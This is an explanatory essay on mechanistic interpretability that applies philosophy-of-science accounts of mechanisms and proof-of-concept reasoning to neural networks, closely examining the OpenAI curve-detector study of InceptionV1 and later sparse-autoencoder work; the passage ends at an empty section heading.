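# Proof-of-principle demonstrations of mechanistic explanation in deep learning: what a successful one would need to show

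## What does it mean to explain a neural network by its mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by finding its working parts and establishing what each of them does. Neural networks are the programs behind current image recognition and chatbots. An automated training procedure, not a human designer, produces the rules a network uses to classify a picture or continue a sentence, and nobody can simply read those rules. Researchers have worked out a few pieces of such networks in detail, and some philosophers and engineers treat these pieces as a proof of principle that networks can be explained this way. Whether they are right depends partly on what a mechanistic explanation has to contain, a question that philosophers of biology took up in the 1990s with cells and brains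 in mind.

### What a trained network consists of

The smallest computing unit of a network is the neuron. It takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a stored number (a weight), adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. For inputs x₁ to xₙ the result is

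a = ReLU(w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

and this number a is the neuron's activation on that input. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 0 turns the inputs 3 and 4 into an activation of 2. The inputs 1 and 4 give it a sum of −2, so its activation is 0. Neurons stand in layers, and each layer takes the activations of earlier layers as its inputs. The first layer receives the raw data, such as pixel values, and the last delivers the result, for instance one score for each category of object.

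Engineers choose the number of layers, the size of each layer and the pattern of connections before training starts. The weights begin at more or less random values, and training adjusts them gradually, over many examples, to reduce the network's errors. The weights and biases are the network's parameters.

Convolutional networks, which mostly process images, slide a small grid of weights (a filter) across the image and compute the same weighted sum at every position, so one filter can detect a vertical edge anywhere in the image. Transformers, the architecture of large language models, treat a text as a row of positions, roughly one per word. Their attention heads move information between positions, computing for each position how much to draw from the others. Their multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers consist of ordinary neurons that work on each position separately.

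Anyone who has a network's weights can compute its output for any input. The philosophers Kästner and Crook (2024) point out in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* that researchers usually also have the architecture, the learning algorithm and the training data. But researchers don't know the network's functional organisation, meaning which parts play which roles and how those roles depend on one another. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, and a list of them doesn't show which ones matter for closing a bracket and which matter for spelling a name.

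### Mechanisms, and how scientists find them

For much of the twentieth century, philosophers of science took explaining an event to mean deriving it from a general law. Bechtel and Abrahamsen observed in *Explanation* that biologists seldom work that way. They searched journal titles and found 302 articles that combined "mechanism" with "protein synthesis" and none that combined "law" with it. The best-known account of mechanisms is in *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000), which defines them as "entities and activities organized such that they are productive of regular changes" from a starting condition to a finishing one. Entities are the things involved, and activities are what they do. When one nerve cell signals to another, it releases molecules, which drift across a gap, bind to receptors on the second cell and change its voltage. An account that left out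 the binding would be incomplete, even if it listed every molecule.

Bechtel and Abrahamsen give a similar definition, in terms of parts, operations and organisation, but they distrust the emphasis on start and finish because many living mechanisms run continuously and respond to their surroundings. Organisation is central to both accounts. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science illustrates why by comparing a sandpile with a clock. Swapping grains in the pile leaves its weight unchanged, whereas a clock depends on the placement and timing of its parts.

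The encyclopedia also describes a test for whether something is part of a mechanism, which the philosopher Carl Craver calls mutual manipulability. If changing the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and changing the behaviour of the whole changes the part, an investigator has good grounds for including the part in the mechanism. Other philosophers have criticised the idea as incoherent, but biologists routinely use something like it when they inhibit a component and watch what happens to the system. The equivalent in a neural network is ablation, in which researchers remove a part's contribution, or replace it with a neutral value, and see what changes.

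A description can meet the definition and still be false. In 1954 the physicist George Gamow proposed that proteins form directly on DNA, with each amino acid dropping into a hole of the right shape. James Watson moved the holes to RNA, a related molecule. The proposal had entities, activities and a clear sequence from start to finish, and Machamer and colleagues count it as a perfectly intelligible explanation. It failed because the RNA that was supposed to contain the holes turned out to be very similar in species whose DNA differed greatly, so it could hardly have supplied the different holes that different proteins would need. A tidy account of a neural network can be wrong in the same way, and its tidiness is not evidence for or against it.

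The usual account of how scientists find mechanisms has three steps. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science*, William Bechtel and Robert Richardson's 1993 book *Discovering Complexity* made two methods of reverse engineering, decomposition and localisation, central to this account.

Decomposition divides a system into candidate parts, or its task into sub-tasks. The heart's task of pumping blood divides into contracting, relaxing and stopping blood from flowing backwards, and the heart itself divides into four chambers and four valves. Most ways of dividing a system don't help to explain its behaviour. Bechtel and Abrahamsen borrow Craver's example of dicing a system into cubes, which would not individually do anything that helps to explain what the system does. They reserve the term "working parts" for pieces that do. A list of a neural network's weights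 is like the cubes because it is complete and accurate but divides the network in places that have no special bearing on what the network does.

Localisation assigns each sub-task to the part that performs it. Cells release the energy in food in three main stages, and biologists in the middle of the twentieth century traced one to the fluid of the cell, one to the interior of the mitochondrion (a small body inside the cell) and one to the folds of its inner membrane. Matching an operation to a part in this way is evidence that both are real. For example, two future Nobel laureates argued in 1949 that the Golgi apparatus, another structure in the cell, was an artefact of the stains used on cell samples, and they could produce lookalikes from similar materials. Serious doubt ended only after one of the two, George Palade, showed that newly made proteins travel to the Golgi apparatus for packaging.

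In their later paper, *Decomposing, Recomposing, and Situating Circadian Mechanisms*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen hold that scientists have not explained a phenomenon until they have recomposed its mechanism, which means putting the parts back together. Their example is the body clock of the fruit fly. In 1971 geneticists found a gene whose mutations made the fly's daily rhythm faster, slower or absent. By 1990 another group had proposed a loop in which the gene gives rise to a protein that enters the cell nucleus hours later and slows down the gene. Once further loops were added, nobody could tell by reasoning alone whether such an arrangement would keep oscillating or die away. Scientists used differential equations with biologically plausible values to show that it would keep oscillating. Researchers studying mammals were then surprised to find that clock cells separated in a dish kept periods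 anywhere from 21.25 to 26.25 hours. The steady rhythm of the whole animal therefore depends on the cells synchronising one another, and studying the parts alone had given only a first approximation.

### Why study a network as one studies an organism?

Most research on explainable AI does none of this. Kästner and Crook describe its approach as "divide and conquer", in which researchers develop a separate method for each kind of question about a system. LIME, a widely used method, fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour around one input to identify which properties of that input most influenced the result. Counterfactual explanations identify changes to an input that would have changed the output, such as changes to a loan application that would have reversed its rejection. Kästner and Crook accept that such methods serve their purposes, but argue that the answers, however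 many one collects, do not together explain how the system turns inputs into outputs, and so give little basis for predicting what it will do with a new kind of input.

Kästner and Crook's main illustration is CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with text. If someone stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have led anyone to expect this, and a method that highlights the label as important does not explain why it matters. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond both to pictures and to written text, which made the error easy to understand and predict. Kästner and Crook invite the reader to imagine a similar weakness in an airport weapons scanner, which has far too many possible inputs to test. The example is a good argument for looking inside a model, but a weaker one for their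 larger claim that safety calls for an account of the whole system, since one kind of neuron was enough to make sense of the error without explaining the rest of CLIP.

Kästner and Crook propose studying complex AI systems the way life scientists study organisms. Training, like evolution, produces structures that no engineer planned, so investigators have to discover them by combining methods, ruling out rival hypotheses and repeatedly revising their account. In response to the objection that biologists do not understand the brain either, Kästner and Crook argue that AI researchers, unlike neuroscientists, know every connection in the system they study, can carry out any intervention with complete precision, and can build systems that are easier to study. They reply to the concern that billions of parameters are too many to examine by arguing that the same patterns recur throughout a network,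 and that a useful explanation need not describe individual parameters.

A deeper worry is that networks may not divide into parts with separate roles. In *Constraints on localization and decomposition as explanatory strategies in the biological sciences*, Silberstein and Chemero argue that neuroscience already contains explanations in which both decomposition and localisation fail, and that mechanists must either stretch their theory to cover them or accept them as counterexamples. Kästner and Crook think decomposability is a matter of degree, and that only a serious attempt to decompose a given network can show how decomposable it is. This reply is reasonable, but it means the question has to be settled mostly by worked cases rather than by general argument.

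### The three steps in a deep network

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) shows how the philosophers' scheme applies to explainable AI (XAI). Its first example is an ordinary convolutional network, which has the entities, activities and organisation in the scheme. The starting condition is a set of parameters and an image. Filters compute weighted sums, ReLU sets the negative ones to zero, and pooling merges the outputs of neighbouring neurons into one. Later layers combine simple shapes into complex ones. Finally, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which are the finishing condition.

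Most of the description so far covers the architecture, which the network's engineers already knew, and would apply equally to a network with random weights that recognises nothing. Rabiza also lists the error-correcting steps of training among the activities, but these help explain how the network came to have its capacity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes that question from how a system's parts give it the capacity now. Mechanistic interpretability is mainly concerned with the second question, and answering it requires describing the structure that training produced.

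Rabiza applies the three steps to neural networks. Researchers decompose a task such as recognising faces into detecting eyes, noses and ears, using techniques that show which inputs activate a component. They localise each sub-task by tracing which components become active and by intervening on them. They recompose the mechanism by rebuilding it from what they have found, as one team did with the curve detectors of an image classifier. Following another paper by Bechtel and Abrahamsen, Rabiza calls recomposition optional, which seems to contradict Bechtel and Abrahamsen's statement that nothing is explained without it. Recomposition can mean working out how the parts fit together, which is necessary on any account. It can also mean building a working model from the parts, which is an additional check. Researchers can skip that check, but then they don't know whether the parts they identified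 would produce the behaviour.

The hardest choice is what to count as a part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) notes that neurons, the obvious candidates, often fail to match any clear role, as do attention heads and filters. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to apparently unrelated things. The superposition hypothesis explains this by proposing that a network stores more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either in one neuron or in a direction, a fixed pattern of activation across many neurons. To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features from a large set. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections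 that, according to its proponents, carries out one computation.

Williams and colleagues doubt that any one of these divisions is the correct one. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without deciding which are the real parts of an animal, and a component at one level is a whole mechanism at the next. On their view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. This standard still excludes Craver's cubes. It also requires anyone who claims to have found "the mechanism" of a behaviour to say what level they are describing and for what purpose.

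### Is a network a mechanism at all?

Some philosophers would object to the project at an earlier step. Rabiza reports a strict standard from Craver's 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*, under which a mechanistic explanation must include every causally relevant part and operation, with no gaps or placeholders. Neural networks seem unsuited to this kind of explanation because they are mathematical objects. Except on some specialised chips, no physical component corresponds to a given neuron, and the computer carries out large matrix multiplications.

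Rabiza's first defence uses the idea of a mechanism sketch, an explanation that omits some structural detail, which comes from Gualtiero Piccinini and Craver. An account of what a network's components compute would be such a sketch, because it describes what any hardware must be able to do to run the network but omits physical details such as voltages. The second defence is that a computing system can be a functional mechanism, whose parts have purposes and whose organised activities explain what it computes, whatever it is made of. Piccinini's example is the Turing machine, an imaginary computer with a tape and a device that reads and writes on it. One can explain its computations by what the tape and the device do, even though nobody has built it. Rabiza allows that hardware sometimes matters, for instance when a processor is too slow for the image recognition in a self-driving car.

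A description of a network that omits the hardware is better called a schema than a sketch. For Machamer and colleagues, a sketch has black boxes that nobody yet knows how to fill, while a schema is an abstract description that scientists can fill in with known parts when they need to. Engineers already know how chips multiply matrices, so the hardware can be filled in. They also remark that an algorithm becomes an actual mechanism once it is written in a programming language and runs on a machine. A running network is therefore a physical process, and although a neuron has no fixed place on the chip, its activation is a number that an experimenter can read and overwrite. That is enough for the kind of test Craver proposed for parts. The objection is then mostly about what to call the explanation. The gaps that matter are in the functional description itself, where a label such as "detects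 sentiment" can stand in for a computation that nobody has worked out.

The philosopher Kathleen Creel raised a more practical doubt in 2020. She calls a system structurally transparent to people who know its sub-components and how they relate, for example from a program's flowchart. In a passage Rabiza quotes, she argued that such a map helps little "when the functional units of the program are tiny, simple, and numerous", as neurons are. Rabiza replies that neurons need not be the units. Researchers have found circuits that span many neurons and features that consist of patterns across them, and a map of these could be informative.

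Rabiza's reply deals with "tiny" and "simple" better than with "numerous". In the language-model study he relies on, the researchers replaced one layer of 512 neurons with more than 4,000 features, so the units became easier to interpret but about eight times as numerous. Circuits may deal with "numerous" better if the same few designs recur across a network. Rabiza claims only a reduction in structural opacity. He grants that going through a network function by function may not reveal the overall algorithm, and that methods that succeed with small models may fail with large ones. He suggests that the best one can hope for may be to study small, local mechanisms, much as neuroscientists do.

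## What can a proof of principle prove?

Rabiza describes his two worked examples, one from image recognition and one from language modelling, as proof-of-principle case studies. Scientists and engineers use that phrase, and its near-synonym "proof of concept", for a single case that shows something can be done, before anyone has shown that it works in general. It is much less clear what else such a case shows. Elliott (2021), in *Proof of Concept Research*, observed that researchers often do such work although the criteria for evaluating it "remain poorly specified".

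### Showing that something is possible

Elliott proposes a framework that includes prototypes, proof of concept demonstrations and post facto demonstrations. In the ordinary sense of the words, a prototype is an early version of a thing, a demonstration uses it to show something, and a post facto demonstration comes after the fact. These distinctions are useful when thinking about neural networks. A new technique for finding features can be a good prototype before anyone has used it to show how a network works, and the best evidence for a proposed circuit may come later, from other people's tests.

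Elliott's illustration comes from theoretical evolutionary genetics. He had already studied one project in that field closely in his dissertation, *The Aims and Structures of Research Projects That Use Gene Regulatory Information* (2017). In that project, the biologists Norman Johnson and Adam Porter wanted to know how two separated populations become different species. One possible cause is that genes that work well together within each population work badly together in hybrids. Geneticists had described such interactions in abstract mathematics, and Johnson and Porter proposed gene regulation as the physical process behind them. In gene regulation, a protein made by one gene binds to a second gene and controls how much the second gene produces.

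In 2000 they tested the idea in simulations. Each run started with two identical populations that evolved separately. At several stages the researchers crossed the two to produce 50 first-generation and 50 second-generation hybrids, and compared the hybrids' average fitness with that of the parent populations. They represented the shapes of proteins and binding sites by numbers, and a smaller difference between a protein's number and a site's number meant a tighter bond. A protein at 1.01 bound tightly to a site at 0.98, while a protein at 1.10 bound loosely to a site at 0.85.

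These numbers corresponded to nothing in a real organism, and bonds in the model could evolve only from tighter to looser. By 2014 the team had switched to a model based on the free energy of binding, which laboratories can measure, and hybrid incompatibility arose in that model too. Elliott reconstructs the questions that guided the project, including whether the first model was any good and how it compared with a similar model that left out gene regulation. He classes them as questions about what is possible. The first simulations could show that gene regulation might drive two populations apart, but not that any actual pair of species had separated this way.

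According to the philosopher Axel Gelfert, a proof of principle sometimes shows that a method is feasible and sometimes provides a "how-possibly" explanation, an example of how a phenomenon could come about. *Not just a theory* (2014), by Maria Servedio and colleagues, presents proof-of-concept models in evolutionary biology as tests of the logic in verbal explanations. Gamow's holes in DNA were a how-possibly explanation of how proteins form. That kind of explanation is not enough for a neural network, because the aim is to find the mechanism the network actually uses.

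People usually cite a proof of concept as evidence about more than the one case. Malaterre and Nghe (2026), in *The logic of proof-of-concept research*, call the likelihood that a result will apply more broadly its projectability. Their formal model has three properties: one that defines the objects under study, one that researchers set out to demonstrate, and one that they promise in the background. In interpretability, the defining property might be being a trained network. The demonstrated property might be that researchers can trace one of the network's behaviours to organised parts, and the promised property might be that they can do this for all its other behaviours. Whether the demonstration supports the promise depends on how often these properties occur together, which the demonstration does not show. Malaterre and Nghe acknowledge that this reasoning isn't deductively valid, so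 a sceptic can accept every result in an interpretability paper and still reject what it promises.

### Four claims of rising strength

The claim that a worked case proves networks can be explained could mean any of four things, and each needs a different kind of case to support it.

The weakest claim a proof of principle can support is that some network has an organisation people can state. A single example establishes this existence claim, but it is interesting only if the network acquired its organisation through training, since anyone can choose the weights of a tiny network by hand and then describe what they do. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) cites three studies as evidence that some models have learned genuine algorithms. Failed attempts on other networks do not count against the existence claim. Only a fault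 in every supposed example, or a general argument that training never produces such organisation, could undermine it.

The discovery claim is that researchers can find the organisation without knowing the answer beforehand. A good test would use a network with a planted mechanism that its builders keep hidden from the people analysing it. Where nobody knows the answer, researchers can at least write down what their account predicts for interventions they haven't yet tried. A method would lose credibility if it missed planted mechanisms or produced an equally neat explanation of a network with random weights. A subtler problem is that researchers may stop looking once they find what they expected, such as edges and lines feeding into a curve detector.

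Neither claim implies much about networks in general use. To support a claim about those, the method has to work on a network trained for some ordinary purpose rather than built to be understood, and researchers have to fix the target behaviour before anyone looks inside. If they pick the behaviour after exploring the network, they have shown that it contains something explicable, which is closer to the existence claim. Repeated failures on ordinary networks, by teams whose methods succeed on small ones, would count against the claim about general use. So would explanations that turned into long lists of special cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi allow for this possibility when they note that models may memorise certain answers or rely on "bags of faulty heuristics". A correct account of such a network might be almost as long as a table of its answers.

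The most ambitious claim is that the method can explain the whole of such a network. Researchers could test this by trying to explain every behaviour or a random sample. If they explained all of 59 behaviours drawn at random from a complete list, they could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of the list was explicable, because a lower share would produce 59 successes in a row less than one time in twenty (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048). But there is no agreed way to enumerate the behaviours of a large language model, and without one "95% of the network" has no clear meaning.

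There is also a general argument against full coverage. Rabiza notes that complex networks often resemble non-decomposable systems, in which each component's behaviour depends heavily on its interactions with many others. He reports the philosopher Daniel Kostić's view that such complexity puts a mechanistic explanation practically out of reach from the start. For systems that do not divide into parts, Rabiza recommends considering network science and topological explanations, which appeal to the overall pattern of connections instead of the roles of particular parts. If such explanations consistently predicted a network's behaviour better than accounts of its parts did, the coverage claim would be in doubt.

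### From two successes to a strategy

Rabiza concludes from his two cases that a coordinated search for the mechanistic organisation of deep networks can explain how they operate at various levels. He also sees no reason in principle why this approach, which has served biology and neuroscience well, should not be similarly fruitful in deep learning.

The variety of the cases supports his argument, since two successes in such different systems are better evidence than two in similar ones. But the researchers also used different methods and showed different things. In the vision case, a team at OpenAI traced and rebuilt a curve-detecting circuit, which concerns how parts produce a result. In the language case, a team at Anthropic divided a layer into features and checked how well people and a language model could interpret them, which mostly concerns which parts there are. Because the two successes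 came from different methods, the variety supports the existence claim more than the claim that a given method is reliable.

The curve detectors are relevant to networks that nobody built to be understood, because they come from InceptionV1, an ordinary image classifier. But by Rabiza's figures, the researchers explained only a family of ten neurons in the fifth layer of a network with 22 layers and between 5 and 6 million parameters. The Anthropic researchers chose a transformer with a single layer, whereas GPT-3 has 96. Neither case comes close to establishing the coverage claim, and Rabiza does not say that it does.

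Two successes are a good reason to try the strategy on harder cases, which is all a research programme needs to get started. Predicting that the strategy will work on those cases requires more evidence, and how much more depends partly on how researchers obtained the first two successes.

### Favourable cases and missing failures

Starting with a promising case is sensible. That choice doesn't weaken an existence claim, since any example will do, but it matters a great deal for claims about networks in general.

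A made-up calculation gives a sense of how much. Suppose an optimist thinks researchers could explain 90% of the behaviours of ordinary networks, and a pessimist thinks 10%. Someone picks two behaviours at random and researchers explain both. The chance of that is 0.9² = 81% if the optimist is right and 0.1² = 1% if the pessimist is, so the result favours the optimist by 81 to 1. Now suppose instead that researchers attempted 20 behaviours and published only their successes. At least two successes are almost certain if the optimist is right. If the pessimist is right, their probability is

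1 − 0.9²⁰ − 20 × 0.1 × 0.9¹⁹ ≈ 0.61.

Learning that there were at least two successes now favours the optimist by only about 1.6 to 1. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts were made can't tell which of these situations applies.

Choosing targets that look tractable has a similar effect even if nobody hides anything. We then learn from the successes how often researchers can explain behaviours that looked easy. If one behaviour in ten looks easy and researchers explain all of those, the share they could explain overall might be anywhere from 10% to 100%. Both of Rabiza's cases look like easy targets. A curve has a simple geometric description and its detectors lie only a few layers from the input, while a one-layer transformer cannot perform computations that span several layers.

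Publishing failures would help, although a failure is harder to interpret than a success. It may mean that the behaviour has no structure people can describe, the method was wrong, or the team ran out of time. A failure is more informative if the same team succeeded in another case with the same method and a similar budget. Researchers could also follow familiar practices from medicine by announcing the target before starting, reporting every attempt, and letting someone else choose some of the cases.

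Selection also happens at more than one stage, which makes it hard to correct for. A laboratory chooses a network and a behaviour and decides what to publish, and then a philosopher chooses among the published results. *Editors’ Overview* (Doorn, Spruit and Robaey 2016) summarises the philosopher Catherine Kendig's view that agency and intention in proof of concept research are spread across the activities of different groups. Kendig is concerned with ethics, but her observation also applies to evidence, because a collection of cases can be unrepresentative even if no single person picked them unfairly.

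### The principle of explanatory optimism

A few successes would carry more weight if there were a general reason to expect others. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism would provide one. This is the conjecture that humans can understand the algorithms by which neural networks generalise. A network generalises when it uses regularities in its training data to handle inputs it has not seen before.

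They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable unless the principle is true. Their account of explanation shows why they might need it. They equate structure with compressibility, so a system has structure if we can describe the process behind it more briefly than the observations it produces. An idealised pendulum's positions over time would fill a long table, but an equation and a starting point are enough to reproduce them. On this account, the world has such structure, training data reflect it, and a network generalises to the extent that it has learned or approximated it. A network that generalises well should therefore contain something compact.

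People can't necessarily understand a description just because it is compact. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that a zip file is a compressed version of a document but does not obviously help anyone understand it, and that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to humans. The principle addresses this by assuming that what a network has learned is the kind of compact description that people can follow.

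The project needs the principle if it aims to explain every network that generalises. Explaining some important behaviours of some networks requires only that those behaviours be understandable, so interpretability could do a lot of good even if the principle is false. Kästner and Crook's view that networks are decomposable to different degrees fits this weaker assumption better.

No finite set of cases could prove the principle, since it covers every network that generalises, including those nobody has built yet. Fairly chosen successes would make it more credible for networks like the ones studied. Refuting it is harder still, because it requires only that an understandable explanation exist, and a team that fails to find one may have looked in the wrong place. Its defenders can also say that a network nobody has explained has memorised its answers instead of generalising, or that people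 have yet to learn the concepts needed to understand it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention a companion paper by Ayonrinde on teaching machine concepts to humans.

Fixing the principle's terms in advance would make it easier to test. A stricter version might be that any network above a certain accuracy on unseen data has an explanation of under a hundred pages from which a trained reader can predict the network's answers to new inputs. Even then, refuting it would require a mathematical proof that no such explanation exists. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require explanations of networks to be falsifiable, but they offer the principle as a precondition of the project. A working assumption that cannot be refuted is reasonable as long as nobody counts it as evidence that the project will succeed.

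A testable version would also have to specify what makes an explanation good enough. Ayonrinde and Jaburi address this in a separate paper that evaluates interpretability methods by their explanatory virtues, the qualities that make one explanation better than another. Their case for the principle already includes several of these virtues. An explanation should compress what it explains and give an understanding that carries over to new cases. It should be causal, falsifiable, and detailed enough for someone to turn it into a program and run it. It should also be faithful, meaning that over a given range of inputs, it closely predicts the network's activations at each layer and not only its final output. These demands can conflict, since a complete list of the weights is perfectly faithful but compresses nothing, and a one-line summary such as "detects curves" leaves out how the network does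 it.

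## What did rebuilding a vision model's curve detectors show?

Rabiza's curve detectors come from InceptionV1, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the categories of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. Between 2018 and 2021, a team at OpenAI studied the network neuron by neuron. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) set out the project's working claims that people can understand a network's features and the weights connecting them, and that similar features form in different networks. Curve detectors made a good first test because they fall between edge detectors, which almost everyone in the field accepted, and detectors for things like ears and faces, which many researchers doubted.

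### Ten neurons that respond to curves

The ten neurons are in a layer called mixed3b. Each responds most strongly to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels that face in one particular direction, and its activation falls off as the curve turns away from that direction. The network developed these curve detectors even though it was trained only to name the object in a photograph.

Olah and colleagues list seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. Four concern what the neurons respond to. In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts the pixels of an image to raise a neuron's activation, and for these neurons the result was always a picture of curves. The researchers also examined the photographs that activated the neurons, tested them with artificial curves, and rotated photographs to see whether one neuron's activation rose as another's fell.

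Photographs were difficult to use as evidence. One of the researchers, Nick Cammarata, sorted more than 800 of them by hand without seeing how strongly the neuron under study had responded. Strong activations reliably went with curves, but they were rare, and many photographs that produced weak activations had no curve that he had noticed. Weighted by activation strength, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55% of the total. The researchers attributed much of the remainder to labelling mistakes, because tracing an activation back to the image often revealed a faint curve that Cammarata had missed. They may well have been right, but the labels are not much of a test of the neuron if its activations can be used to correct them.

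Drawn curves avoid this problem, since nobody disputes what is in the drawing. The team varied the radius and orientation of the curves and found that the best ones raised a neuron's activation up to 24 standard deviations above its average on photographs. Straight lines and sharp corners had much less effect, and colour made little difference. But barely visible changes to a drawing sometimes moved the activation by several standard deviations, so "detects curves" describes the neuron's general behaviour but omits some of the detail.

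### From edge filters to curves

Two more of the arguments come from the weights. A neuron in mixed3b computes its weighted sum over a five-by-five grid of positions in the previous layer, so it has 25 weights for each earlier neuron. If the earlier neuron is a simpler curve detector with the same orientation, the weights form an arc of positive numbers on this grid, surrounded by zeros and small negative numbers. The sum is therefore large when the image contains a short piece of curve at each point along the arc. For a simpler detector with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, so a curve facing the opposite way lowers the activation.

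The earlier layers follow the same pattern. The first layer contains edge filters. Later layers combine these into rough lines, then into proper lines and small curves, and finally into the ten curve detectors. At each stage, the positive weights follow the outline of the shape the next neuron detects. The weights also rotate with the detector's orientation, so a description of one detector also describes the others once it is rotated to match. This repetition makes it possible to describe a circuit of about 50,000 parameters in a paragraph. Later neurons that respond to circles and spirals take the curve detectors as inputs, as one would expect.

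Olah and colleagues acknowledged that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights. Their grids also merge two successive steps of the network into one and ignore a ReLU between them, so even the weights they display are a simplified version of the real circuit.

Building curves from lines is also roughly what anyone would have guessed the network does. Its high-low frequency detectors are better evidence that the researchers could find something they weren't expecting. These neurons respond when one side of an image patch has fine detail and the other side is smooth. They puzzled the team until it worked out that this contrast often marks the edge of an object in front of a blurred background.

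### Setting the weights by hand

The seventh argument made the case famous. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of a blank network by hand to the values their account called for, without any training. Olah (2020), in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a conference talk, said the rebuild had hundreds of neurons over five layers and that a small Python program had filled in the weights. The researchers then showed the artificial and the natural neurons the same drawn curves. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones".

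Rebuilding the detectors is better evidence than a label or a picture. The label "curve detector" doesn't explain how the neuron works, and a feature visualisation shows only which inputs excite it. Both could be right even if the explanation in terms of lines and arcs were wrong. Building the circuit requires choosing a number wherever the verbal account was vague, and a bad choice will show up as a detector that responds to the wrong things. Copying the original weights would have reproduced the detectors perfectly without showing that anyone understood them, whereas a short program that generates tens of thousands of weights is the kind of compact description that Ayonrinde and Jaburi equate with structure.

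On its own, the rebuild would be only a how-possibly explanation, showing one way a network could detect curves. It is evidence about InceptionV1 because the team based the rebuild's design on InceptionV1's weights and kept the same intermediate stages. In turn, the rebuild guards against misreading those weights by showing that the pattern researchers found in them is enough to produce the curve detectors' response.

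Olah and colleagues called the exercise a "cleanroom reimplementation". In software engineering, this usually means that programmers who have never seen the original code write a replacement from a description of what it does. The exercise did not meet that standard. According to the contribution notes in *Curve Circuits*, Olah made the artificial network and also had the earliest understanding of how the curve neurons are built. He could have filled gaps in the written account from memory without noticing. A stricter test would be to give the written account to a programmer who had never looked inside InceptionV1 and see whether their detectors worked.

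### How close was the match?

The word "approximate" and the statement in *Zoom In* that the handmade weights "significantly mimic" the original detectors don't specify how large the remaining differences were. The drawn curves used as test images varied in radius and orientation, the two properties the account was about. The handmade detectors did not cope with changes of colour and texture as well as the natural ones do. That is a serious omission, because ignoring colour and texture is a large part of what makes it hard to find curves in photographs. The rebuild largely succeeded as an account of the response to clean drawings, but it lacks part of the mechanism for responding to curves in photographs. A useful figure would be the share of the variation in a natural neuron's activation, over randomly chosen photographs, that its handmade counterpart reproduces.

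A harder test is to put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1 in place of the natural ones and see how well the whole network performs. By a later account the team did make such a substitution and compared performance. The result of a test like this is easy to misread, because a network of about 10,000 neurons may hardly miss ten of them. It needs three measurements: the accuracy of the intact network (A), the accuracy with the curve detectors ablated (B), and the accuracy with the handmade ones in their place (C). The fraction of the lost performance that the replacements restore is

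(C − B) / (A − B).

As a hypothetical example, if ablation lowered accuracy from 70% to 67% and the handmade neurons raised it to 69%, they would have restored two thirds of the lost accuracy. Reporting only the one-point drop from 70% to 69% would make the replacements look better than they are. If colour and texture can disrupt a detector's response, the detector would probably do worse on this test than on drawings.

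For a different circuit, Olah did report an effect on the network's final answers. InceptionV1 handles left-facing and right-facing dog heads in two mirrored pathways, which inhibit each other before later neurons combine them. Removing a neuron for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This shows that the neuron affects the network's output, which responses to drawn curves cannot show. But it does not test the explanation of how the neuron works, whereas the rebuild did test the explanation of the curve detectors.

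The curve circuit has 50,000 parameters, about 1% of the model's total. In the same talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of the network's 10,000 or so neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. Not all of these neurons had been studied as closely as the curve detectors. The researchers had expected to spend a week on the curve family and spent months, although they also said that the basics of a neuron family are usually clear at a glance. A glance provides a label and a picture, so most of the 3,000 neurons were explained to a lower standard than the ten curve detectors. Olah told his audience that no human being understood any non-trivial neural network, and proposed a full explanation of InceptionV1 as a challenge for the field.

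### The missing orientations

Although *Zoom In* describes the curve detectors as together covering every orientation, the team's own plots showed two large ranges of orientation to which none of the ten neurons responded much. The researchers thought "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two very different orientations, helped fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with sparse autoencoders. These approximate the activations x of a layer as

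x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where each dᵢ is a direction across many neurons, fᵢ(x) is how strongly the corresponding feature is active, and b is a constant. Training includes a penalty that keeps most of the fᵢ at or near zero. Gorton trained the autoencoders on activations from ImageNet photographs and, for the part of mixed3b that contains the curve detectors, allowed eight times as many features as there were neurons. She then repeated the earlier team's test with drawn curves. Some of the features closely matched the known curve neurons, and others responded to orientations in the gaps.

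One of the double curve neurons also split into three features, one for each of the two orientations and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, and trained two more autoencoders with a stronger penalty. The mixed feature became weaker and the two pure ones stronger. This fits her suspicion, but it also means that the number of features found depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

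These findings are consistent with the account of how the ten neurons work, but they suggest that the ten were an incomplete list of the network's curve detectors. Further study of those ten would not have revealed the others. Gorton supports the new detectors with photographs, visualisations and responses to drawn curves, but she does not trace a circuit through the weights or rebuild the detectors, as was done for the original ten. She presents her results as examples rather than a systematic case.

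### Two famous examples, read again

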